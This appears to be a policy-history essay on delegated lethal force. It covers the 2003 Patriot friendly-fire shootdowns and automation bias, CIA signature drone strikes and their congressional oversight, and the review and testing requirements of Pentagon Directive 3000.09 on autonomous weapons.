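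Identification failed for several reasons. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure might have prevented the Tornado from replying to that form too, but the board still counted the missing codes as a factor. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

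The board thought if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board considered this crew fully trained, although its training covered generic threats and not how to recognise false alarms.

Investigators for US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the launch, but it also faulted the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the planning of flight routes. The British account is more useful because some transponders will always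 fail, and the other arrangements then determine whether anyone dies.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

About a day later, a Patriot radar south of the Iraqi city of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003) relays a newspaper report that the battery prepared to fire and that the pilot responded with an anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar dish but hurt nobody. It is unclear what the Patriot crew saw on their screens. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary, the pilot also mistook the battery for an enemy one. Pilots were already afraid of Patriot. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes an account of aircrews who manoeuvred hard and frantically called radar planes to get a battery to break its lock.

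After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch. Batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic mode. A launcher could not fire until someone returned it to ready.

This precaution failed on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier from a mission near Karbala. According to Central Command's reconstruction, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected what appeared to be a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target, so the reports seemed to confirm one another.

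Hawley's explanation is that the missile track was false and came from electromagnetic interference between radars. A radar measures distance from the time *t* that its pulse takes to travel to an object and back at the speed of light *c*:

distance = c × t / 2

If a Patriot radar picks up the echo of a neighbouring radar's pulse, it may measure the echo's travel time, *t*, from the wrong starting point. An error of 10 microseconds would shift the object's apparent position by 1.5 kilometres, and a changing error could make the object appear to move very fast. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol proposed that two similar radars following one aircraft in the same mode could create a "ghost" missile in this way. His explanation is a guess, but it fits Hawley's account. If it is right, the agreement between the two batteries was poor evidence of a missile,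 because ghosts appeared precisely when two radars followed the same aircraft.

The officer directing the battalion's air battle then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Central Command's summary instead describes an order to launch, but *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports Hawley's version. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battery before the incident, learned from his sources that the order to ready the launchers set off an automated launch of two missiles. A function on the console could have shown the crew whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check. According to Hawley, the interceptor's own seeker searched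 for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on White's aircraft.

The crew of another battery, about 100 miles further south, saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 in White's flight change to that of a missile. Riggs's sources told him that the battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The account relies on unnamed soldiers. If it is accurate, the second pilot survived because a crew with the same equipment had more time and was willing to doubt what the equipment showed.

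### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

From August 2003 to June 2004, a Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's performance, and it published a summary of its classified report. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the task force counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley adds the two shootdowns to reach 11 launches against targets, of which 18 per cent were fratricides. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, also includes the F-16 incident and gives 3 out of 12, or 25 per cent. Hawley's figure is a better measure of how often Patriot fired at its own side, because the battery near Najaf never launched in the F-16 incident.

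These missiles arrived amid some 41,000 coalition flights, which the task force described as a ratio of about 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries could have detected every flight, there would have been 41,000 × 60, or about 2.5 million, chances to make a mistake. An error rate of one in a million would produce two or three friendly-fire shootdowns.

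The ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles also made "trust the system" bad advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that the computer labels one friendly flight in 2,000 as a missile and never overlooks a real one. It would classify 99.95 per cent of friendly flights correctly, but 41,000 flights would still produce about 20 false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A missile symbol would be right less than a third of the time. If the enemy fired 500 missiles instead, the symbol would be right about 96 per cent of the time. Patriot's automatic procedures suited such heavy missile attacks, but the task force judged them a poor match for Iraq.

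The task force also found that the encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly and that Patriot batteries, radar planes and Navy ships did not reliably share what they detected, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

Commanders could not have solved the problem by forbidding Patriot to shoot at aircraft, because its role in this war was already limited to missile defence and self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. Postol pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the Iraqi air force was grounded, so nobody had any reason to fire at a plane. But both crews thought they were obeying the restriction.

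### Who knew before the war

Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, after the Army returned from the Gulf War very pleased with Patriot. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, failed to persuade them, and set out his reasons in a paper. The paper was unpublished until a version appeared in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). One of the Army's investigators later told him that everything that happened had been predicted in the 1992 paper.

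Tests before the war also showed that the computer misclassified objects. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully fix this, and operator training and battle procedures did not cover it. The contractor, the Army's developers, its testers and his own profession all overlooked such problems or played them down, usually as training issues to fix later. Meanwhile, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. The crews became good at routine drills and believed they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

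Psychologists call unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations *automation bias*. The Patriot crews learned it from their trainers and commanders. It also results from the job itself, because people are bad at monitoring a system that is almost always right and taking over within seconds when it is wrong. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

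People well beyond the development offices knew about the problem. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Joint Forces Command, a senior headquarters that ran exercises for all the services, confirmed in April 2003 that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in March 2000 and April 2002. Before the invasion, Riggs was in a battalion command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him they had nearly brought down a Navy F/A-18. One officer was writing daily reports about false missile tracks, which he said went to higher command. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but an internal Army report later found that nobody had told the Patriot units in Kuwait that supported the Marines.

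By 31 March, two days before White's death, Central Command was investigating a possible software problem, as OODA Loop (2003) reported at the time. In his last e-mail home, White named American Patriots as one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. His father told Riggs that the pilots' only warning was the news that the Tornado had been shot down.

The public record stops at the military headquarters. Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's states whether a defence secretary, a minister or any legislator knew before the war that Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles. The full report and the Army's findings were classified. Investigators also lacked evidence because, according to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in White's case had been working. Parliament received the British findings in May 2004, when the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told members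 that no single cause was to blame. Central Command released its summary of the F/A-18 case in December 2004, more than 20 months after the aircraft was shot down.

### Concealment or bad engineering

*Machine Failing* offers an explanation that doesn't assume anyone hid anything. Under the Pentagon's usual "waterfall" method, officials set a weapon's requirements, contractors build to them, and soldiers test the result near the end, when changing the design is too expensive. Raytheon followed this sequence after winning a contract to modernise Patriot's software in 1985. Auditors found that in earlier cycles the Army had gone ahead with production even though tests had identified major problems. On this view, other people had built the faults into Patriot years before the operators used it.

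The evidence about the crews strongly supports this explanation. The crews followed their training and, in the Tornado case, their rules of engagement. They had nothing to gain from shooting down a friendly aircraft, so in Feaver's model there was no shirking to detect or punish. The Army's board still recommended reprimanding the officer who readied the launchers on 2 April for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command eventually disciplined nobody.

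Hawley writes that air-defence systems had to remain under "positive human control". This rule might have served as a check, but he says that nobody had clearly defined the term and that officials treated a person at the console as enough. It is similarly doubtful whether the brief approvals of machine-made target lists in Gaza amount to human control. The law Hawley cites is a weak basis for the rule, because its wording covers strategic defences against ballistic missiles in the early stages of flight, not a battlefield system like Patriot.

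Principal-agent theory is more useful for explaining why known faults went unfixed, a failure that left even the Defense Science Board "puzzled". Programme offices had to keep to schedules and budgets. When a test exposed an equipment fault, they had to plan a correction, and an independent evaluator monitored their progress. For a training fault, the evaluator could inform the commands responsible, but nobody had to reply. Officials who called misclassification a training issue therefore removed it from monitoring, whether or not they meant to.

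Hawley saw this happen in a 2006 test of improved Patriot software. Fratricides similar to those in Iraq still occurred too often, yet his team came under enormous pressure to support the software's release, and the formal request for release left out most of the human problems. The test was after the war, so it is only indirect evidence of how officials handled earlier results, but it shows that people could give a superior a false impression without hiding any document.

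Secrecy also stopped embedded reporters from acting as a fire alarm. Their ground rules barred Riggs from reporting the false tracks he had seen in Kuwait. The military had a good reason to keep the weakness from Iraq, but the rule also kept it from the public, Congress and the families of pilots. After the war, the Army's published account of Patriot's performance did not mention that friendly aircraft had appeared as missiles. However, officers did send reports up the chain of command, and *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper from that September, acknowledged that training and interoperability problems may have contributed to the friendly fire.

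The published evidence therefore favours the engineering and training explanation for the shootdowns. Supervisors watching the crews more closely would have seen them doing exactly what the Army had taught them. The offices that failed to act on earlier warnings fell into inaction without deciding to, and what each office was accountable for encouraged this.

### What the armed forces changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, reacted first. After White's death, it barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request approval, so Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot at. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing when he wrote in 2017.

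The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe requires an operator's explicit consent before the battery engages a track, replacing the improvised use of standby that failed on 2 April. The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

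Training changed less than the equipment did. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built around difficult cases and feedback, and units gained access to the extra simulators, but the Army did not reorganise its training around the method. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, reported after a later test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still not much longer, that soldiers left their posts before they became proficient, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

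## CIA drone strikes after 2008: targets chosen by pattern of behaviour

The CIA first struck Pakistan with a drone in 2004, and President George W. Bush greatly expanded the strikes there in the summer of 2008. Patriot crews had fired at aircraft that a computer labelled as missiles, but people chose the CIA's targets and fired its missiles, so its drones were not autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Political leaders still delegated a rule for deciding which strangers to treat as enemies.

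### Strikes on people without names

The NBC News report *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes* (Engel and Windrem, 2013) describes two kinds of CIA drone strike. In a *personality strike*, the CIA establishes who someone is before attacking. In a *signature strike*, it attacks unidentified people who behave like militants. Analysts track where an unknown man goes and whom he meets, calls and emails, then compare these contacts with those of known militants. A former senior intelligence official told NBC that at the height of the campaign in Pakistan, in 2009 and 2010, up to half of the strikes were signature strikes.

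Because a signature strike has no named target for a superior to accept or reject, the superior approves a type of pattern in advance and analysts decide later which men fit it. Someone has to decide how many calls to a suspect are too many, and whether a rifle is evidence in a region where ordinary tribesmen carry one. These choices resemble setting the confidence threshold in a weapon's software, and a politician is just as unlikely to hear of them. Israel's target-selection software in Gaza later automated similar inferences.

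Half a dozen current and former counterterrorism officials told NBC that signature strikes generally killed combatants. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence in 2009 and 2010, argued that soldiers constantly shoot back at people they cannot identify, and that drone operators know better whom they are killing than gunners firing artillery. He is probably right about artillery, but a soldier under fire at least knows that somebody has attacked him, while a drone crew may have only an analyst's inference.

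### What Obama heard in January 2009

The journalist Daniel Klaidman's book *Kill or Capture* (2012), excerpted in Newsweek, gives the fullest account of how President Obama learned of the practice. On 23 January 2009, three days after the inauguration, CIA director Michael Hayden told Obama about a strike planned for that day in Pakistan. The missile hit the wrong compound and killed a tribal elder and four members of his family, two of them children.

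Obama questioned Hayden the next day and heard about signature strikes for the first time. Hayden's deputy, Steve Kappes, explained that the CIA could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity but did not always know who they were. "That's not good enough for me," Obama replied. Hayden argued that attacking groups killed more militants and made the survivors afraid to gather. Obama relented on two conditions. Only the director, or the deputy in his absence, could now approve a strike, and the White House could later withdraw the authority for signature strikes.

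Klaidman relied on unnamed sources and must have reconstructed the dialogue. Kappes's words differ slightly in the book, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, and again in Klaidman's interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2012). The three versions agree in substance, but they all come from Klaidman, so they do not corroborate one another. Bob Woodward, another journalist, had reported that Hayden told Obama the strike missed its main target but killed five al-Qaeda militants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked the strikes, pointed out that in Klaidman's account Obama instead learned of the civilian deaths within hours. Both accounts could be right if Hayden's first report was wrong and someone soon corrected it.

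Obama's later decisions are better evidence that he understood the practice. In March 2009, according to Klaidman, he refused a military plan to attack a series of training camps in Somalia because officers could not locate the one leader they wanted. In 2012 he allowed the CIA to make signature strikes in Yemen. He also kept separate rules for the armed forces, which needed his approval for each attack outside conventional battlefields, and the CIA, which could strike in Pakistan without it.

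### What the overseers could see

US law requires a president to sign a written *finding* before a covert action and to report it to the congressional intelligence committees. A finding can cover a whole programme, so a reader might learn from it that the CIA could kill members of al-Qaeda, but not what the agency's analysts accepted as evidence of membership.

The committees also received notice of each strike shortly after it happened. A former senior CIA official recalled that they did little more than receive these notices until 2009. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, then arranged for staff to hold monthly reviews at CIA headquarters. The reviews seem to have begun in January 2010, according to Airwars, and staff had held 35 by February 2013.

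The Los Angeles Times' *Congress zooms in on drone killings* (2012) reports that on these visits, aides watched sharp video of recent strikes, read intelligence that had justified them and sometimes examined telephone intercepts. They did not see the CIA's internal cables about the attacks, according to The New York Times' *Deep Support in Washington for C.I.A.’s Drone Missions*. "I can watch video all day long -- I'm not an imagery analyst," one senior aide said. Even video that shows a missile hitting the right truck can't show whether the men inside were militants, which is the main question in a signature strike.

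Even the number of dead was hard to check. After a strike in June 2012, aides said the video proved that an al-Qaeda leader had died alone, while local officials had reported 15 deaths. The findings of the Bureau's researchers in Pakistan differed greatly from the aides' account, according to a MintPress News reprint. The aides may have seen only part of the attack.

Congressional officials believed their reviews had made the CIA more careful but struggled to name anything that had changed. One senior aide could not recall seeing an inappropriate strike. That could mean the CIA was careful or that the reviewers had no way to recognise a mistake. Legislators did not always want restraint. In 2013 two senior Republicans complained that the CIA had not yet killed Mohanad Mahmoud Al Farekh, an American in al-Qaeda. Pakistani forces arrested him the following year.

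Feinstein trusted the CIA's casualty figures even though she accused the agency of lying to her about torture. When reporters asked her why, she replied, "That's a good question, actually." Her committee also had not seen some of the legal opinions it was supposed to apply. She had asked for nine Justice Department opinions on targeted killing, and by early 2013 senators had seen two, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported.

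In May 2013 Obama approved written guidance for strikes outside war zones. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and it allowed lethal force only against a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". A secret annex exempted the CIA in Pakistan, where most of the strikes took place, from the imminent-threat condition but not from the rule protecting civilians. The Wall Street Journal revealed the exemption in April 2015. Chesney (2015), in *Waiving the "Imminent Threat" Test for CIA Drone Strikes in Pakistan?*, noted that officials already read "imminent" very loosely, so he thought the annex mainly let the CIA attack people who threatened Afghans or other allies instead of Americans. The government released a redacted version of the guidance only in August 2016, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union.

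### The strike that killed two hostages

In January 2015 the CIA attacked an al-Qaeda compound near Pakistan's border with Afghanistan. It killed two aid workers whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage there, Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian. It also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American member of al-Qaeda, without knowing he was there.

Obama announced the deaths on 23 April and took responsibility. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015) is the best public evidence of how the system worked. Earnest said that Obama had not approved this strike individually and that it targeted the compound rather than a particular person. After hundreds of hours of surveillance, officials had been nearly certain that al-Qaeda leaders used the building and that no civilians were inside. Earnest added that such assessments went to a "red team" of analysts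 from outside the operation, who look for weaknesses in the intelligence.

American officials later told Lo Porto's family at a meeting that a red team had examined the intelligence before the strike, and that a later review found that everyone had followed the guidelines. The family's lawyer described the meeting in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim’s family* (2016). An Italian autopsy found no blast wounds on Lo Porto, which suggests that he suffocated, perhaps underground.

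If the hostages were in a cellar, watching the roof for longer would have added little. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of such compounds contain a hostage. If surveillance would reveal a hostage 95 per cent of the time, seeing none reduces the probability that one is there to about 0.1 per cent. If captors keep hostages underground and surveillance would reveal them only 10 per cent of the time, the probability remains about 1.8 per cent. Analysts who mistake the second situation for the first will feel nearly certain without good reason. Earnest said that al-Qaeda went to great lengths to hide hostages, so the danger was foreseeable. A review limited to whether officers had followed the procedure could not show that the procedure was inadequate.

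The CIA's inspector general investigated whether a drone had filmed Weinstein in 2014 and, if so, why the agency lost track of him, according to an Associated Press report carried by WHDH. Officials disagreed about whether the footage showed him.

Lo Porto's family accepted €1.2 million, the first known payment of its kind to relatives of a civilian killed by a drone outside Afghanistan or Iraq. Fire-alarm oversight worked in this case because the victims' governments and families could demand answers. Relatives of Pakistani victims rarely could. The New York Times wrote that the White House explained the deaths only because the victims were Westerners.

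### Counting the dead

In July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published official totals for the first time. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers both CIA and military strikes from January 2009 to December 2015. It reports 473 strikes, which killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. For the same period, Serle (2016) gave the Bureau's range as 380 to 801 civilian deaths. Zenko (2016), in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, averaged three independent counts to get about 474 civilian deaths, though that figure includes strikes under Bush and in early 2016.

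The government and its critics probably reported different civilian death counts because they classified the same deaths differently. Classified records that NBC reviewed list about 600 people killed in 114 strikes in 2010 and 2011, and only one of them as a civilian. About a quarter of the dead were "other militants", a label the CIA used when it could not determine which group they belonged to. The agency counted a dead person as a combatant unless most of the evidence after the strike indicated otherwise, officials told NBC, but such evidence is hard to find for someone who has not been identified.

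A strike on Datta Khel in March 2011 shows how much this rule could matter. The CIA recorded 20 to 22 dead militants. Villagers and Pakistani officials said the strike hit a community meeting about mining rights and killed 38 non-combatants.

ODNI denied that officials treated every military-age man near a target as a combatant. Its range for non-combatant deaths also includes people for whom there was insufficient evidence of combatant status, the reverse of the rule NBC's sources described. The practice may have changed, or ODNI may have reclassified old cases. ODNI's other explanations were that the government had intelligence unavailable to outsiders and that terrorist groups planted false reports in local media. Both are plausible, but outsiders can't use either to check individual deaths.

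Classification may not explain the whole gap. The Bureau's minimum for all deaths was 2,753, and the official minimum was 2,436. Serle called these totals strikingly similar, but they differ by 317, almost exactly the difference between the two minimums for civilians, which is 316. The Bureau might therefore have counted some three hundred civilians whom the government missed altogether. The minimums come from different methods, so this match could be a coincidence. Comparing individual strikes would settle this, but ODNI published only totals.

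### Who was kept in the dark

The CIA arguably did not shirk, because it did what its principals in the White House and the intelligence committees wanted. Obama learned of signature strikes in his first week, kept them and approved the exemption for Pakistan. The intelligence committees knew about the programme, funded it and resisted Obama's plan to move it to the Pentagon. The principals without information were the voters and most of Congress, as they would be again when presidents delegated cyber operations by secret order. In 2012, 26 lawmakers, including one member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Obama that the campaign had virtually no transparency, accountability or oversight. ProPublica's *Stacking Up the Administration's Drone Claims* (2012) documented that government lawyers argued in court that the CIA's strikes were secret while officials praised them to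 reporters.

Unlike McNamara, who did not know what crews could do with a Minuteman, Obama knew that he had allowed attacks on unidentified men. But he lacked a reliable measure of how well the method worked. To learn how often those men were really militants, he depended heavily on the CIA, which had chosen them as targets. His advisers had told him for years that an accident like the hostages' deaths would never happen, a former counterterrorism official said in the Durango Herald. He did have some warning, because officials outside the CIA found its casualty figures so troubling that they complained to the White House. One called the method "guilt by association", according to ABC News' *President Obama's Difficult, Deadly Decisions on Counter-Terrorism in Spotlight* (2012).

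### The rules since 2016

An executive order of July 2016 required ODNI to publish casualty totals every year. ODNI reported 53 strikes and one non-combatant death for 2016, while Purkiss (2017) gave the Bureau's count as 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths. The Trump administration published no summary for 2017, and in March 2019 President Trump revoked the requirement, which his officials called superfluous. Congress had separately ordered the Pentagon to report civilian deaths from its own operations, so the change mainly ended public reporting on the CIA's strikes.

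Presidents have also repeatedly changed who approves a strike. In 2017 Trump replaced Obama's guidance with rules that made agency heads mainly responsible for proposing and carrying out strikes, according to the ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill*. In October 2022 Biden required presidential permission for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones, and near certainty that no civilian would be harmed (Kokotakis, 2023). Trump rescinded Biden's rules on 30 January 2025 and restored his own, which were still the policy framework in the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Military commanders can now order airstrikes without case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

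The White House's 2026 account lists the places where the US military used force in 2025, including Yemen, Somalia and the eastern Pacific, but gives no number of strikes or deaths. In February 2026, *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) discussed reports of new American drone strikes in Yemen that officials had denied. In August, the Washington Post reported that the CIA appeared to have flown surveillance for attacks on three boats near the Galápagos Islands, in an operation separate from the military's acknowledged strikes on suspected drug traffickers. One boat, the Fiorella, vanished in January with eight Ecuadorian men aboard. According to *CIA Involved in Covert Strikes on Ecuadorian Boats, Report Says* (Zhang, 2026), survivors of the other attacks said they had only been fishing, and the US government had offered no evidence to the contrary.

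## Directive 3000.09: what the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons requires

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs how Department of Defense staff develop, test, approve and use weapons that do part of the work of finding and attacking targets. It aims to make "unintended engagements", attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, less likely and less harmful. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current one. The directive is public and its core has changed little since 2012, whereas presidents since Obama have rewritten the rules for drone strikes several times, mostly in secret.

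Every weapon under the directive must meet rules on design, testing, training and legal review. Some also need approval from three top officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handles requests for this approval, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the news site Breaking Defense.

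### Which weapons count

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and to non-lethal as well as lethal force. Seven categories fall outside it:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
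- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Excluding unguided shells and manually guided missiles matters little, because they don't select their own targets. Excluding mines is odder, since a mine that explodes under any passing truck does, crudely, select and engage a target without an operator, but other policies and treaties regulate mines. The exclusion of cyber capabilities matters more, because malicious code can spread through a network and select what to damage without anyone monitoring it. The last exclusion leaves out decision-support software.

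The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. A drone that the CIA developed for itself would not need approval under it.

Timing also limits the directive. Horowitz stressed that it does not cover science and technology work, the early research that comes before a weapons programme. Senior approval is required only at "formal development", which begins at Milestone B, the decision to start detailed engineering, for the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. A laboratory can therefore build a prototype that searches for its own targets without the three officials' approval. There is a reasonable case for this, because reviewers can't judge a weapon that exists only as an idea, but by the time they see a design, its supporters have usually spent money and made promises. The directive defines "fielding" more strictly, as any operational use, even of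 a prototype, excluding only tests, exercises and experiments.

### Who decides that a weapon needs review

The service or agency that owns a weapon makes this decision first. It must submit an autonomous weapon for senior review unless the intended use fits one of four exemptions:

1. The weapon is semi-autonomous and has no mode in which its owner intends it to act as an autonomous weapon.
2. It is operator-supervised and defends a crewed platform, or an installation with people in it, against sudden or massed attacks, selecting only materiel, which means equipment and not people.
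3. It is operator-supervised and defends deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, again selecting only materiel.
4. It applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming electronics.

The second exemption would have covered Patriot in automatic mode. The Tornado that Patriot shot down would presumably have counted as materiel, even though it carried two men. The third exemption was added after 2012 and, unlike the second, does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. An armed drone that escorts other drones deep into enemy territory might therefore qualify as defensive.

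Officials must have acquisition rules that require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt from review. The directive says this "should" happen before development and again before fielding. But nobody outside the service that owns the weapon has to agree with the reasoning, and a working group of specialists advises on whether a weapon needs review only when the service asks. The service, which gains most from a fast programme, therefore decides whether its superiors will examine the weapon. Principal-agent theorists warn about this kind of arrangement.

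The exemptions also depend on how the owner intends to use a weapon, not on what it can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how crews use them. Such restrictions can lapse without any change to the hardware. The Army's early instruction not to use Patriot's automatic mode, for example, lapsed in the 1991 Gulf War.

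Regional commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without senior approval. A commander who turned on a dormant autonomous mode for an attack would be breaking the directive, which is shirking in Feaver's sense. Washington might not find out, since the directive does not require an inspection to catch the violation.

### Tests for every weapon

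Semi-autonomous weapons that the three officials don't review must still pass tests, whichever purchasing route a programme uses. Engineers must verify that the hardware and software meet their specifications and validate that the weapon suits its purpose. Testers then try it in development and in realistic operational conditions, and must look for unintended behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can retrain the software quickly on new data.

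The tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" of three things. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended; if it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator. It must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

The directive does not give a number for acceptable risk or failure. In its glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which leaves the political choice of how many mistaken attacks are acceptable to an official little known to voters.

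Demonstrating a low rate of error also takes many tests. If a weapon attacks the wrong thing with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake is

P(no mistakes) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Testers need about 300 trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below one in a hundred, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below one in a thousand. Few programmes could afford to fire that many missiles, so testers rely on simulation, which the directive encourages. A simulation can run thousands of times overnight, but it includes only the problems that someone thought to put in. A modeller might omit, for example, the interference between radars that probably produced Patriot's false missile tracks.

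After the first operational trials, programmes must collect data and retest changed software to check that critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the retesting requirement covers changes resulting from machine learning. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sets many of these standards, though the Pentagon has since cut that office sharply.

### The two approvals

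A weapon that fits no exemption needs two decisions, and the three officials who make each one must check a list of conditions.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
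| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits of time and area | The design keeps within them, stops or asks | Not listed separately |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | Not listed separately |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises both | Safeguards exist, and monitoring can detect changes in data, use or surroundings |
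| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct faults quickly |
| Operators | Not listed separately | Training is adequate and the controls are clear |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The AI principles the department adopted in 2020 require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the most concrete of these for autonomous weapons, because it means people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

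The first review mostly examines a design and plans, while the second examines evidence, so it is strange that the fielding list has no separate item for risk to non-targets or for limits of time and area. The general testing rules still require a weapon to respect those limits, so the gap is partly a drafting problem. But an official who worked only from the fielding list could approve a weapon without asking whether it was more dangerous to bystanders than its designers had promised.

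The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 text created, supports both reviews. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the testing director and the Joint Staff. Contractors cannot sit on it. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz presented the group in 2023 as part of an update that also added the department's newer AI policies to the directive.

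The group's main value is that testers and lawyers can read a submission alongside the policy staff. A tester reading the 2006 request to release Patriot's new software, for example, might have noticed what it left out. However, the group only advises the three officials, who make the decision. The directive gives the group no power to inspect a programme that has decided it is exempt.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. The directive does not define how much difference is substantial. This omission matters more for a model that engineers retrain every few weeks than it did when software changed every few years.

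### What a waiver leaves in place

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the under secretaries named above or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The deputy secretary can then set aside both approvals and the conditions attached to them. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A law from the 2026 budget year, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises, added a requirement to notify Congress of each waiver.

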